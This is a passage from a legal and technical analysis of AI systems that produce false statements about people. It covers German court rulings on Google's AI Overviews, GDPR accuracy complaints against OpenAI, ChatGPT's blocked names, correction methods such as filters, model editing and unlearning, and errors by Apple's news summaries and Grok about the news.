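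Reports differ on whether the Frankfurt court attributed the Overview to Google. heise's *Lawsuit against Google AI* reports that the court left the question open. PPC Land reads the ruling as rejecting Google's claim that Overviews merely contain third-party information, and quotes the judges' doubts that Google lacks influence over the output. Both are probably partly right, since the judges were sceptical of Google's argument but could dismiss the case without deciding it. Vetrugno counts Frankfurt, with Hamburg and Munich, as part of a convergence among German courts. That seems too strong, because Google won in Frankfurt and the court may have left attribution undecided.

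### Does Berlin disagree?

Four days after the Munich judgment, another regional court appeared to reach the opposite conclusion. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode, a feature that answers questions in a chat. When users asked for cheaper imitations of the company's perfumes, both features named products and linked to the sellers. The company argued that Google was infringing its trademarks and competing unfairly, but did not claim that the lists were inaccurate.

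A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the mark in its own commercial communication. The EU's highest court has held, for instance, that Google does not use a trademark merely by letting advertisers choose it as a search keyword. The Berlin court treated the AI features similarly, because ordinary users understand them as a new format for search results and would not think that Google was selling the perfumes. The unfair competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume company are not competitors, and Google earned nothing from the links in the answers.

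This is a different question from the one in Munich. Suppose a magazine publishes an article about cheap alternatives to famous perfumes. The article is the magazine's own statement, and the magazine would be liable if it falsely accused a perfume maker of fraud. But the magazine does not use the brand names to sell its own perfume. An Overview could likewise be Google's own statement without Google using the trademarks in it, so both rulings can be correct.

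The perfume company could also sue the sellers of the imitations, who had made the comparisons on their own websites, while the Munich publishers had only Google to sue over the invented connection. The perfume company told the court expressly that its case was not about whether Google had failed to act after learning of a violation, so the Berlin ruling does not settle what Google must do after a complaint.

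The two courts' reasoning is harder to reconcile than their results. LG Berlin II wrote that users do not expect Google to create its own content, and that Google does not determine what its AI's answers contain. In the court's view, the answer depends only on which third-party information matches the query. The Munich court found that Google had created new statements and that only Google could influence the algorithms. Both courts were describing the same product, and their descriptions cannot both be right as general accounts of how it works.

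The Berlin description fits an accurate summary fairly well, but not one in which the system invents something. No third party had published the claim that the Munich publishers were connected with the two companies, so third-party information alone cannot explain why it appeared. On Durkin's reasoning, users who believe that an Overview only summarises its sources have more reason to trust a false accusation in it.

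SKW Schwarz, another German law firm, reads both rulings as applying the same principle: a provider loses the special protection of a neutral intermediary once people understand an output as the provider's own statement. That reading helps show what the rulings share, but a developer cannot use it to predict how the next court will rule. Grünecker prefers the Berlin approach, partly because attributing every answer to the provider could lead providers to remove too much lawful content. This concern is more serious for accurate summaries of criticism than for invented claims, which nobody has a good reason to preserve.

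The two courts would most likely disagree over an Overview that accurately repeats a newspaper's mistake. Under the Berlin court's reasoning, the claim would be the newspaper's, while the Munich court would probably treat it as Google's too, as it did with the customer complaints. Google may find such an error harder to spot, because comparing the Overview with its source would show no discrepancy.

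Neither court binds the other, and a higher court may take some time to settle the matter. Google said in June that it would appeal the Munich ruling, which was not yet final, according to Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026). The *Germany* entry in Digital Policy Alert's database of technology regulation lists the injunction as in force. At the end of August, the version of the judgment in Bavaria's legal database (LG München I) named no appeal court, and no appeal decision appears to have been published by early December 2026.

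All four of these were interim injunction cases, which German procedure does not allow to reach the Federal Court of Justice, so even a successful appeal would not produce a ruling from that court. A decision of 12 May 2026 by the higher regional court in Hamm is more likely to lead to one, because the judges gave permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice. Vetrugno describes the Hamm decision as imposing a similar responsibility under unfair competition law.

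## The Holmen complaint: accuracy as a data protection duty

The Munich judges did not apply data protection law because it protects people, not companies. It gives individuals a claim that none of the plaintiffs so far has used. Silicon UK reports that in August 2024 a Norwegian named Arve Hjalmar Holmen asked ChatGPT who he was and read that he had murdered two of his sons. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb filed a complaint for him under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway. The complaint was still pending in late November 2026.

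### An answer that only Holmen read

noyb (2025) reproduces the answer in its complaint. Two boys aged 7 and 10 had supposedly died in a pond near their home in Trondheim, and Holmen was serving 21 years for killing them and trying to kill a third son. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. But Trondheim is his home town, he does have three sons, and the age gap in the answer was close to the real one. A neighbour who recognised the true details would have had some reason to believe the rest.

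Holmen wrote to OpenAI and received a template reply. The complaint alleges that the answer could harm him if it leaked in his home town, but not that anyone else saw it. A defamation claim would therefore probably fail for lack of publication, which data protection law does not require.

By the time noyb filed the complaint, ChatGPT had started searching the web when users asked about people, and this change had stopped it from generating the murder story. According to a report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, noyb and Holmen still feared that the model retained false information about him.

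noyb asked the Norwegian regulator, Datatilsynet, to order OpenAI to delete the output and to "fine-tune" the model (train it further) until it gave accurate results about Holmen. It also wanted a temporary restriction on the use of his data, and it suggested a fine. One heading in the complaint mentions notifying everyone who received the output, although the request below it does not. The GDPR has a rule on this. Article 19 requires a company that corrects or erases data to tell each recipient, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. A user who had asked about Holmen would seem to count as a recipient, if OpenAI could find that user in its records. None of the American or German plaintiffs asked for anything similar.

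### What the GDPR requires

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information about an identifiable living person. Its duties fall on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use the data. A regulator therefore does not need to decide whether an answer is OpenAI's own statement. Four provisions matter most here:

- Article 5(1)(d), the accuracy principle, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. The controller must take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay.
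- Article 16 gives people the right to have inaccurate data about them corrected, which lawyers call rectification.
- Article 17 lets them have data erased on certain grounds, for instance because the company used it unlawfully. It makes an exception for freedom of expression and information.
- Article 85 tells countries to create exemptions for journalism where free expression needs them.

None of these rights depends on harm to reputation. Nora Tideswell, the ferry treasurer in the invented case, could object to the June answer that police "are investigating" her simply because it was out of date.

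Correction does not require fault either, but fines and compensation do. The EU's Court of Justice held in December 2023 that regulators can fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. The maximum fine for breaching the accuracy principle is €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the fine goes to the state. People can sue for compensation under Article 82, including for distress, but the company is not liable if it proves that it was not at fault. Holmen has not asked for compensation, and a regulator could not award it.

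Unlike defamation law, the protection covers only living individuals, so Tideswell could use it but Brackwater Ferries could not.

A newspaper that printed the same error about Tideswell could often rely on the journalism exemption, but OpenAI probably could not. The Court of Justice reads journalism broadly, as disclosing information, opinions or ideas to the public, but in *Google Spain* (2014) it doubted that running a search engine qualifies. Answering one user in private looks even less like journalism. A newspaper whose chatbot answers from its own archive would have a better argument for the exemption.

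### A wrong birth date

noyb had already brought a simpler case. In April 2024 it complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure, who, Fortune (2024) reports, was noyb's own founder, Max Schrems. A wrong birthday is hardly defamatory, so the complaint tests the accuracy rule by itself.

Schrems asked OpenAI to correct or erase the date. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), the company answered that it could not correct the date. It could block answers to prompts containing his name, but that would suppress everything about him. This is a fair objection to blocking, because people have good reasons to look up a well-known campaigner.

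But OpenAI's reply did not mention the option of having ChatGPT tell users that it does not know the date. noyb complained that ChatGPT guessed instead. Declining to answer would not be rectification, since users would not learn the right date, but it would stop the inaccuracy without hiding the rest of Schrems's public life. OpenAI might answer that in 2024 it could not reliably make a model do this for one fact about one person. A regulator would have to test that claim, and none has yet published a decision on it.

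Schrems had also asked what data OpenAI held about him and where it came from, as Article 15 allows. noyb says the company disclosed nothing about the sources. If the model made up the date, OpenAI may have had no source to disclose, but it could still have said what it knew about its training data.

### Whether a warning is enough

OpenAI's terms warn that, because machine learning is probabilistic, answers may not accurately reflect real people or facts. In the Holmen complaint, noyb treats this as an admission that the model cannot comply with the accuracy principle. That goes too far, because the principle requires reasonable steps, and a company can take them and still expect some errors. noyb's lawyer Maartje de Graaf went further in 2024, saying that a system without accurate and transparent results "cannot be used to generate data about individuals". Her standard is close to Walters's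 argument that releasing ChatGPT was negligent in itself, and would stop nearly every assistant from answering questions about people.

OpenAI's best argument relies on the fact that accuracy under the GDPR depends partly on what the data is for. A bank can accurately record that a customer has a 30% chance of missing a payment, even if the customer then pays on time. If users understood ChatGPT's answers as likely strings of words, a false answer might be an accurate record of a guess.

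The European regulators' taskforce on ChatGPT accepted part of this in May 2024. According to the law firm William Fry, it acknowledged that OpenAI was processing the data to train a model and not to provide accurate information. But the taskforce expected that users would take the answers as fact. Reuters' *EU data protection board says ChatGPT still not meeting data accuracy standards* (2024) quotes its conclusion that OpenAI's warnings help to prevent misunderstanding but "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle". William Fry adds that OpenAI must prove its measures work.

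The taskforce's report does not bind any court, but on this point it seems right. The answer about Holmen gave the boys' ages, the month of their deaths and the length of the sentence, with no sign that any of it was a guess. The warning helped OpenAI in *Walters* because a Georgia court had to consider how a reasonable reader would understand the text, whereas the accuracy principle mainly concerns the data itself.

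The warning is an even weaker defence once somebody has reported a particular error, because Article 16 does not contain the words "every reasonable step". OpenAI can say that nobody could have prevented every false birthday, but that does not justify still giving the wrong one for Schrems after he has supplied the right one.

### Is the false claim inside the model?

noyb wants OpenAI to change the model as well as its answers, which raises the question of whether a model contains personal data at all. The Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) sets out the case that it does not. Software first cuts text into fragments, so the name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller". Training then adjusts billions of numbers that represent how the fragments relate to each other in different contexts. The Commissioner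 argues that neither the fragments nor these numbers are information about Mia Müller. "Mü" and "ller" often occur together because of patterns in German, not because of anything about her.

Researchers have extracted personal details from models. The Commissioner replies that such attacks take so much expertise and money that they may not count under European law as a realistic way to identify someone.

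The argument about fragments is too broad, because an ordinary database also stores a name as pieces that mean nothing separately. Whether people can retrieve the information matters more. Holmen got his home town and the number of his sons by asking a plain question. The Commissioner points out that a model can also match the truth by chance, which is possible here because Trondheim is a large city and having three sons is not unusual. An analysis published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, argues that storage is the wrong question.

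In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, took a different position from Hamburg's. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says that personal data from the training set may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. Regulators have to examine each model, and should treat it as anonymous only if the chance of extracting data about the people in its training set and the chance of obtaining such data through queries, even by accident, are both insignificant. The EDPB added that data obtained this way may be inaccurate because the model inferred it statistically. The German federal regulator (BfDI) started from the EDPB's view in its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* (2025).

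The disagreement matters less than it appears to for most people who want a false answer corrected. The Hamburg Commissioner accepts that someone a chatbot misdescribes can demand rectification and, where appropriate, erasure of the output. But the Commissioner does not think the accuracy principle applies to the model itself. On that view, OpenAI could comply by filtering the answer or having the chatbot search the web, without changing the model. The EDPB's view gives a regulator more room to order changes to the model.

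Even that might not give Holmen quite what he wants. No newspaper had reported the supposed murders, so the story was probably never in the training data, and the model may have only a tendency to invent something when a user asks about an unfamiliar name. OpenAI cannot delete that tendency as it would delete a record, but it could train the model further and then ask about Holmen many times, in different words, to see whether the story returned.

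Whether a model stores personal data matters more in practice for models that other companies can download, such as Gemma, the Google model in Starbuck's lawsuit. If Hamburg is right, a company that only keeps a copy on its server is not processing anyone's personal data. Once it runs a chatbot on that copy, it has to handle correction requests about the chatbot's answers itself.

### Italy's fine

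Italy's regulator, the Garante, came closer than any other to enforcing accuracy. On 30 March 2023 it temporarily stopped ChatGPT from using data about people in Italy, after a fault showed some users the titles of other people's chats. Its other concerns included false answers about people. On 11 April it suspended the ban, subject to several conditions listed in its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024). One required OpenAI to offer a tool on its website through which people in Italy, including those who had never used ChatGPT, could get inaccurate data corrected or, if that was technically impossible, erased.

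The order was sensible because it did not let OpenAI use the difficulty of correction as a reason to do nothing. At the end of April the company reported that it had created a form for objections and erasure. It was still researching rectification, but people could send requests by email or through the same form. Schrems's complaint a year later suggests that OpenAI still had no way to correct a birthday.

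In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, though not for inaccuracy, and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) lists breaches concerning the legal basis for training, the privacy notice, age checks, the failure to report the March 2023 fault to the Garante, and an earlier information campaign that OpenAI had not carried out as ordered.

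The Rome court annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 without considering whether OpenAI had broken any of these rules. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in Europe deals mainly with that country's regulator. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish Data Protection Commission recognised it as OpenAI's European establishment on 15 February 2024. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, and it had sent Ireland its files on continuing ones. The court held that the whole case should have moved to Ireland because the Garante had not yet made a final decision. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) reports that other national regulators had already handed over their files.

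### Waiting for Dublin

noyb had tried to keep Holmen's complaint away from Ireland, whose regulator it accuses of protecting companies by inaction. It named only OpenAI's American company and argued that the Dublin office was a formality. LinkedIn showed 22 employees there, mostly in sales and customer support, while the decisions about the model came from San Francisco. The argument had some support, since the EDPB had said in February 2024 that a European headquarters counts as a main establishment only if it takes the decisions about how the company uses data. noyb also pointed out that Italy had disregarded the Irish office when it opened another investigation in March 2024. The Rome ruling makes that example much less useful.

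The Holmen case did not stay in Norway. noyb's log of the complaint records that the Irish regulator had taken the lead by 30 June 2025, and a copy of the log from 24 November 2026 shows no later entry. Schrems's complaint also went to Ireland. The Austrian regulator first tried to arrange a settlement, then found in September 2024 that it was not solely responsible for the case. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that an Irish complaints unit had the case by January 2025. In late October 2026, two and a half years after the case began, noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still listed the complaint as pending.

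These delays may not be unusual. PPC Land (2026) describes a complaint about Meta that was filed the day the GDPR took effect in May 2018 and was still in dispute in January 2025, when an EU court ruled against the Irish regulator. Complaining to a regulator costs nothing, which matters to someone like Holmen, who has no lost contracts to sue over. He could also go to court, since Article 79 lets people sue a company where they live. That might be faster, but he would have to pay for a lawyer and persuade a judge to order a correction even though ChatGPT no longer produces the story.

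## ChatGPT's blocked names: how a false answer can be corrected

OpenAI told Max Schrems in 2024 that it could not correct his date of birth but could block prompts containing his name. Late that year, ChatGPT users noticed that some names already triggered a block. If a prompt contained "David Mayer", ChatGPT returned the message "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found the same for two American law professors, Jonathan Turley and Jonathan Zittrain. Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT's Banned Names* adds the Australian mayor Brian Hood, the television presenter David Faber, and Guido Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority.

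ChatGPT had generated false accusations against at least two of the people whose names were blocked, Hood and Turley. The block stopped the accusations but also kept users from getting a true account of either man.

### Hood, Turley and the wrong David Mayer

In 2005 Hood, then chief financial officer of Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of Australia's central bank, discovered that the company was bribing foreign officials and reported it. He told The Courier that ChatGPT generated several paragraphs about the scandal with correct names and dates, then added that he had spent 30 months in jail for it. He found out because members of the public had seen the claim, according to Reuters' *Australian mayor readies world's first defamation lawsuit over ChatGPT content* (2023). The Batemans Bay Post reports that his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to remove it. Hood says OpenAI ignored his lawyers'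 letter at first and, after several reminders, pointed to its disclaimer.

But OpenAI did change ChatGPT. According to The Courier, a newer version described Hood's role correctly, while the older one returned an error message when users asked about his past. The changes reduced the damages he could expect, and a trial would have cost him tens of thousands of dollars, so he dropped the case. A Techdirt reader had noticed the error message about a month after Hood threatened to sue. It was still appearing in December 2024, which is odd if newer versions could already answer correctly. OpenAI may have extended the block to the newer versions or never removed it.

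ChatGPT had accused Turley of sexual harassment on a trip with law students to Alaska that never took place, citing a *Washington Post* article that did not exist. Turley did not threaten anyone. In *Ghosted by ChatGPT*, Turley (2024) writes that OpenAI never contacted him and that the block had lasted more than a year. MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative advocacy group, still could not get an answer about him that April. Zittrain says he never asked for a block. Scorza had publicly explained how to use data protection law to have ChatGPT delete personal data, and Techdirt suspects OpenAI dealt with his own request by blocking his name.

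OpenAI explained little about the blocked names. Its spokesman told The New York Times (*Why wouldn't ChatGPT say this dead professor's name?*) that ChatGPT may withhold some information about people "to protect their privacy", but would not discuss individual cases. The company's only explanation for blocking Mayer's name was that a tool had flagged it by mistake. ZME Science reports that OpenAI removed that block less than a day after promising a fix.

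Nobody outside OpenAI knows which David Mayer the tool flagged. Some users suspected the banking heir David Mayer de Rothschild, who denied asking for the block. Another possibility was a drama professor in Manchester who died in 2023 at 94. A Chechen militant had once used his name as an alias, and the professor lost travel plans and access to his money because of a terrorist watch list. A filter that matches names has the same defect as that watch list, since it affects everyone called David Mayer.

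### Asking OpenAI for a correction

People can now ask OpenAI to keep inaccurate information about them out of ChatGPT's answers without threatening a lawsuit. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a form for these requests. Applicants must supply proof of identity, their reasons and links to the relevant chats, but someone who heard about a false answer from a neighbour may have no link. OpenAI also judges accuracy from what the applicant sends and "cannot independently investigate disputed facts". Hood could send court records, but Turley would have a harder task because he would have to show that something never happened. It would help him that the newspaper article ChatGPT cited does not exist.

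The form offers removal. For correction, OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026) promises to consider requests in light of the law and "the technical capabilities of our models". OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) lists 76,626 correction requests worldwide in 2024. The company completed almost 99% of them at least in part, with an average response time of under 72 hours. These requests were probably mostly about account details, such as a misspelled name, rather than ChatGPT's answers, since the page gives failure to verify an account as an example of why OpenAI might refuse a request.

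### Filters and instructions

A developer can intervene at several steps to prevent a current assistant from claiming that Hood went to prison, and the choice of step affects what the model can do. When a user asks about Hood, the assistant may search the web. Its software then gives the model the question, any pages it found and the developer's standing instructions. The model drafts an answer from these and from its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. Other software can check the draft or block it before the user sees it.

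An output filter compares the model's finished draft with a list of forbidden words and replaces any answer that contains one. ChatGPT's filter must have checked the model's output as well as the prompt, because a user who asked ChatGPT to read "reyam divad" from right to left also got the error. The filter seems to have been part of the ChatGPT website only. Gadget Review's *ChatGPT's Mysterious Name Block Raises Censorship Concerns* reports that the underlying models handled the names normally in developers' own software. Another company's chatbot built on the same model could therefore have continued to call Hood a criminal.

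Filters are fast, as the removal of the Mayer block shows, but they are hard to target precisely. A filter for "Brian Hood" blocks every other Brian Hood and misses an answer about "the mayor of Hepburn Shire". A filter for "Hood" near "prison" would let most true statements through, but it would also block the statement that Hood never went to prison. Using a second language model to check the meaning of a draft answer would be more precise but slower, and it would also make mistakes. Because a blocked name ended the chat wherever it appeared, a law student who pasted in a reading list that included one of Zittrain's books would have lost the conversation.

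A filter also stays in place when the developer replaces the model, which is useful if the new model has the same fault but harmful otherwise. The block on Hood's name apparently remained after ChatGPT had stopped making the error.

Unlike a filter, an instruction can supply the correct facts. The developer adds a sentence, such as "Brian Hood of Hepburn Shire reported the bribery at Note Printing Australia and never faced charges," to the text that the model receives with every question. The instruction takes effect immediately, and the model can apply it to questions in any wording and distinguish this Hood from others with the same name.

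There is decent evidence that a correction in the prompt also improves a model's answers about related facts. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes a test called RippleEdits, which changes one fact and then checks whether the model updates others that follow from it. Three methods of editing weights often failed to update the related facts. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better, because the model could connect it with other things it had learned. A model with the instruction about Hood would therefore have a good chance of correctly answering whether a former prisoner had ever led Hepburn Shire.

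The main limit is space. One sentence about Hood takes up almost none, but a developer could not attach a hundred thousand such sentences to every chat. The developer would have to keep them in a database and insert only the relevant one, and a question that doesn't name Hood might not match any entry.

### Pages and drafts

If an assistant took the prison claim from a website, the obvious remedy is to get the website to correct it. The assistant's search index then has to pick up the new version, which might take hours for a busy news site and weeks for a neglected blog. The correction helps with every assistant that uses the page. If the owner refuses, the developer can rank the page lower or exclude it, which takes effect sooner but also hides the page's other content. The developer can also add a reliable account of Hood's role, such as a court record, or rank it higher.

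Correcting pages does not help if they were already accurate, as in the Keene and Munich cases. According to Bot Mutiny, Keene's amended complaint alleges that Google was still showing false Overviews about him in late September 2026, about sixteen months after he first complained.

For errors like these, the developer can use software to check the draft. The software splits the draft into separate claims, looks for a passage in the retrieved pages that supports each one, and deletes or rewrites any claim without support. No page would support the claim that Hood spent 30 months in jail, so the software should remove that sentence and keep the correct paragraphs around it. This check works before anybody complains, whereas the previous methods do so only if the developer already knows about the error. However, it slows the answer and removes some true statements that the search didn't cover.

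The errors that Suzgun and colleagues found in answers about BBC stories give a rough idea of what such a check could achieve. It would be best at catching misread pages and lost qualifiers, but these were rare. It would miss a much more common error, in which the answer accurately repeated a page about something slightly different. Where the search had found nothing relevant enough, the check could detect that the answer had no support, and the assistant could search again or decline to answer. This would spare the subject a false accusation, even if the user did not learn the truth.

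### Changing the model itself

None of these methods changes the model's weights, so the prison story could return whenever the instruction is missing or the search fails. Researchers have tried to remove such errors from the weights themselves by editing individual facts.

The usual methods treat one layer of the model as a kind of lookup table. When the model processes Hood's name, earlier layers produce a list of numbers, *k*. Multiplying *k* by the layer's weights, *W*, gives an output that makes some continuations more likely, here the ones about jail. The method calculates a small change to the weights, Δ, so that the same input leads to a different output, *v*, which favours "whistleblower". AlphaEdit, which *Believe It or Not* (2025) treats as the state of the art, also tries to keep other facts as they were:

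$$(W+\Delta)\,k_{\text{Hood}} \approx v_{\text{new}}, \qquad \Delta K_0 \approx 0$$

Here *K*₀ contains the inputs for a large sample of facts that the edit should not change. It protects only facts that resemble those in the sample. On a small model the calculation takes seconds or minutes. But "the mayor of Hepburn Shire" produces a different *k* from "Brian Hood", so the edited model may still output "jail" for that phrase.

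Researchers therefore check an edit for three properties, which *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) calls reliability, generalisation and locality. Reliability means that the model now answers the original question about Hood correctly, and generalisation means that it still does so when someone rephrases the question. Locality means that it still states neighbouring facts correctly, for instance that other people pleaded guilty in the same scandal.

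Early papers on model editing reported nearly perfect scores. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) tested whether the methods worked as well in ordinary use. The researchers took questions from standard quizzes that models had answered wrongly, edited in the right answers and asked again. The edits succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with about 96% in earlier work. Much of the difference arose because the earlier tests gave models help that a real user would not. Those tests fed the model the correct answer word by word, asked it only to predict the next word, and cut off its output where the correct answer ended. When the researchers made many edits to one model in sequence, the methods failed badly by the thousandth, which matters to a developer with thousands of complaints. The models were small, including the 2023 model Llama-2-7b-chat, so the exact figures may not apply to a system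 like ChatGPT.

*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) suggests why edits are so fragile. It found that leading methods failed on simple questions containing a negation, apparently because an edit creates a shortcut from a name to certain words, which the model then produces regardless of the question. This is a problem for correcting accusations, since much of the correction concerns what Hood did not do.

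A slower alternative is to train the model further on many documents that contain the correct account. *Believe It or Not* compared this with AlphaEdit and with prompting. The researchers had a language model write articles, textbook passages and other documents consistent with an invented fact, then trained a second model on them. They tested whether the fact affected answers several steps removed from it and whether it survived direct challenges. Models trained on documents often passed these tests, while AlphaEdit and prompting did not implant the fact deeply. But without certain precautions, such as a marker at the start of each document, the trained model tended to bring up the new fact in reply to unrelated questions. A model corrected this way about Hood might mention bribery whenever somebody asks about his council.

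The facts in that experiment were false, and those that contradicted basic knowledge about the world were less robust. A true correction about a little-known mayor should be easier, because it fits with everything else the model has learned. Other researchers are trying to avoid changing the shared weights. *EngramEdit* (2026) puts updates in a separate memory, which should make a single correction easier to inspect or undo.

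### Why forgetting may not help

Unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never seen certain documents. The developer trains the model to be less likely to produce those texts while rewarding it for keeping its other abilities. This makes sense for a leaked medical file, but it is a poor fit for Hood's case because probably no document ever called him a convict. The training data contained true reports in which his name appeared near words like "bribery" and "jail". Unlearning them would remove the fact that he was the whistleblower, and a model may well invent more about a person when it has less information about them.

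Unlearning is also less thorough than it looks. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had been made to forget part of their training data. With unlearning methods designed to preserve general usefulness, the models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average. Rounding each weight to four bits, a common way to compress a model to fit on a cheaper computer, raised that figure to 83%. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often restored the old values.

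The last option is to build a new model from better data. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes several stages of development, from preparing the data to evaluation after release, and a developer could act at each one. It could remove pages that defame Hood, add reliable ones and later train the model to answer "I don't know" when it lacks the information. Building a new model can take months and costs far too much to do for one person, but developers regularly train new models and can add corrections to the next one. Even then, the model may get a fact wrong if the data contains it only once or twice, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' example. Training the model to answer "I don't know" is likely to help more people than any single correction, including people who never find out what an assistant has said about them.

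### Last week's event and last decade's

Nora Tideswell, the invented ferry treasurer, has a different problem from Hood's. An assistant says police are investigating her because it relies on an outdated March report. If the developer finished training the model in January, the weights contain nothing about the missing money, so editing or unlearning would have nothing to change. The developer can correct the answer, possibly within the hour, by indexing the May report that police cleared her and ranking it above the March one.

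The version of ChatGPT that defamed Hood in early 2023 answered questions about years-old events from its training alone, so nobody could have corrected it by changing a web page. Once ChatGPT began to search the web, the results could hide such errors, as they apparently did for Holmen, but the errors may still appear when a user turns search off.

Tideswell could end up with the same problem as Hood. The March articles about her are likely to be in a later model's training data. If there are many of them and only one short report that police cleared her, the model may learn the accusation better than the outcome. Getting the old articles updated is therefore worthwhile even after the assistant starts answering correctly.

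### Gemma, the model nobody can recall

Most of these remedies assume that the developer runs the model, but anyone can run a downloaded copy of Gemma without Google.

On 30 October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn wrote to Google about Gemma's claims about Starbuck and also complained of an answer about herself. Asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, the model generated a story about a state trooper and a 1987 election campaign, with links to news articles that did not exist. Blackburn first ran for the state senate in 1998. She asked whether the story came from the training data or a later stage, and what Google would do to remove it. The next evening Google announced that it was withdrawing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for developers. According to the TechCrunch article reprinted in the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Google Pulls Gemma from AI Studio* (2025), Google said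 that it had never meant Gemma for consumers and that non-developers had been asking it factual questions. Developers could still use the models through their own software.

The withdrawal made it harder for a casual user to come across the story, but it did not change the model. Senator Blackburn wrote in a second letter, quoted in *Blackburn Holds Google's Feet to the Fire* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025), that more than 200 million people had downloaded Gemma and that hundreds of applications had been built on it. She added that Gemini did not invent an accusation when given the same question, and took this as proof that Google could have prevented the error. It is fair evidence that Google can do so in a product it runs, where it can add searches and filters. It is weaker evidence about Gemma, which is small enough to run on ordinary computers and has less capacity to store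 facts about individuals.

Google could publish a corrected Gemma, or a small file of changes to apply to existing copies, but it could not make anyone install either. Many developers have also trained their copies further, so a change calculated for the original might not work on them. The Next Web (2026) reports over 100,000 such variants and more than 400 million downloads by April 2026. Unlearning would be particularly risky because people who run models at home often compress them, which can bring back the removed material.

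The companies that run the copies can add their own filters, instructions and searches if they know about the problem. Blackburn would have to find each company and write to it. By April 2026, Google was again offering a Gemma model in AI Studio. Google's *Gemma 4* invites developers to try the new version there or download the weights.

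## Errors about the news itself: Apple's summaries and the broadcasters' tests

Hood, Turley and Blackburn could complain because the false statements named them. Many errors about current events involve no accusation against anyone, or mainly harm the news organisation whose name appears on them. In December 2024 an iPhone feature showed some BBC readers a false headline that Luigi Mangione, accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson in New York, had shot himself. The BBC had never reported this.

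### A headline the BBC never wrote

The feature, part of Apple Intelligence, replaces several notifications from one app with a short summary. Apple had launched it in Britain that week, according to BBC News' *BBC complains to Apple over misleading shooting headline*. The false summary appeared under the BBC's name. The BBC complained to Apple, which declined to comment.

Apple's summaries also misstated alerts from other outlets. Willison (2024) notes that a *New York Times* alert about an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister became "Netanyahu arrested". ChannelNews' *Apple’s Controversial AI-Powered News Summaries Suspended* reports that a BBC Sport alert about a different tennis player became a claim that Rafael Nadal was Brazilian and had come out as gay.

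The phone already had the right text and changed its meaning while shortening it, so a better search would not have prevented any of these errors. The BBC's story was accurate, so the BBC could not fix the problem by editing it. Willison believed that a small model on the phone wrote the summaries. If so, Apple probably had no record of who saw which false headline, and nobody could have sent those readers a correction.

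Apple first promised to make clear which notifications its AI had summarised. Such a label would not have told readers when a summary was false. Reporters Without Borders, a press freedom group, wanted Apple to remove the feature. In January 2025 Apple suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. Engadget's *Apple pauses AI notification summaries of news alerts in latest iOS beta* reported the change in a test version of the iPhone's software. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that summaries continued for other kinds of app. iDownloadBlog's *Apple has temporarily disabled notification summaries for news and entertainment* quotes a new warning for those other apps that the feature could "misrepresent the meaning of the original notification".

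Apple's customers lost very little from the suspension because they still received the original alerts. If a chatbot stopped answering questions about the news, its users would get nothing in place of the answers, so other developers are unlikely to follow Apple's example. Apple brought the news summaries back in September 2025 as an option, with a warning that summarising may change a headline's meaning.

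### Nine states and a ballot deadline

Joe Biden withdrew from the US presidential race on 21 July 2024. Within hours, xAI's Grok was telling users on X that the ballot deadline had already passed in nine states, but all nine still allowed changes to the presidential candidates on the ballot.

Only paying subscribers could use Grok, and it carried a disclaimer that they should verify its answers. But posts sharing the answer reached millions of people, according to a letter that the Office of the Minnesota Secretary of State (2024) and election officials from four other states sent to Elon Musk on 5 August. Grok kept repeating the claim until 31 July.

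When the officials wrote to X, they wanted something broader than a correction. They asked it to send people with election questions to CanIVote.org, a site run by the states' election officials, as OpenAI had already arranged for ChatGPT to do. On 21 August X told them that it would direct users to Vote.gov, a federal site. ABC News' *Social platform X edits AI chatbot after election officials warn* (2024) reports that the recommendation appears before Grok's own answer.

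This is a sensible remedy for election rules because it covers every state and works for mistakes that nobody has reported yet. It also spares the developer from tracking fifty sets of deadlines. But the false answer may still appear underneath, and the change did nothing for people who had seen the July posts. The officials had public attention three months before an election, but no court order or regulation behind them. Someone reporting a wrong deadline for a town council vote would not have that attention.

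### What 271 journalists found

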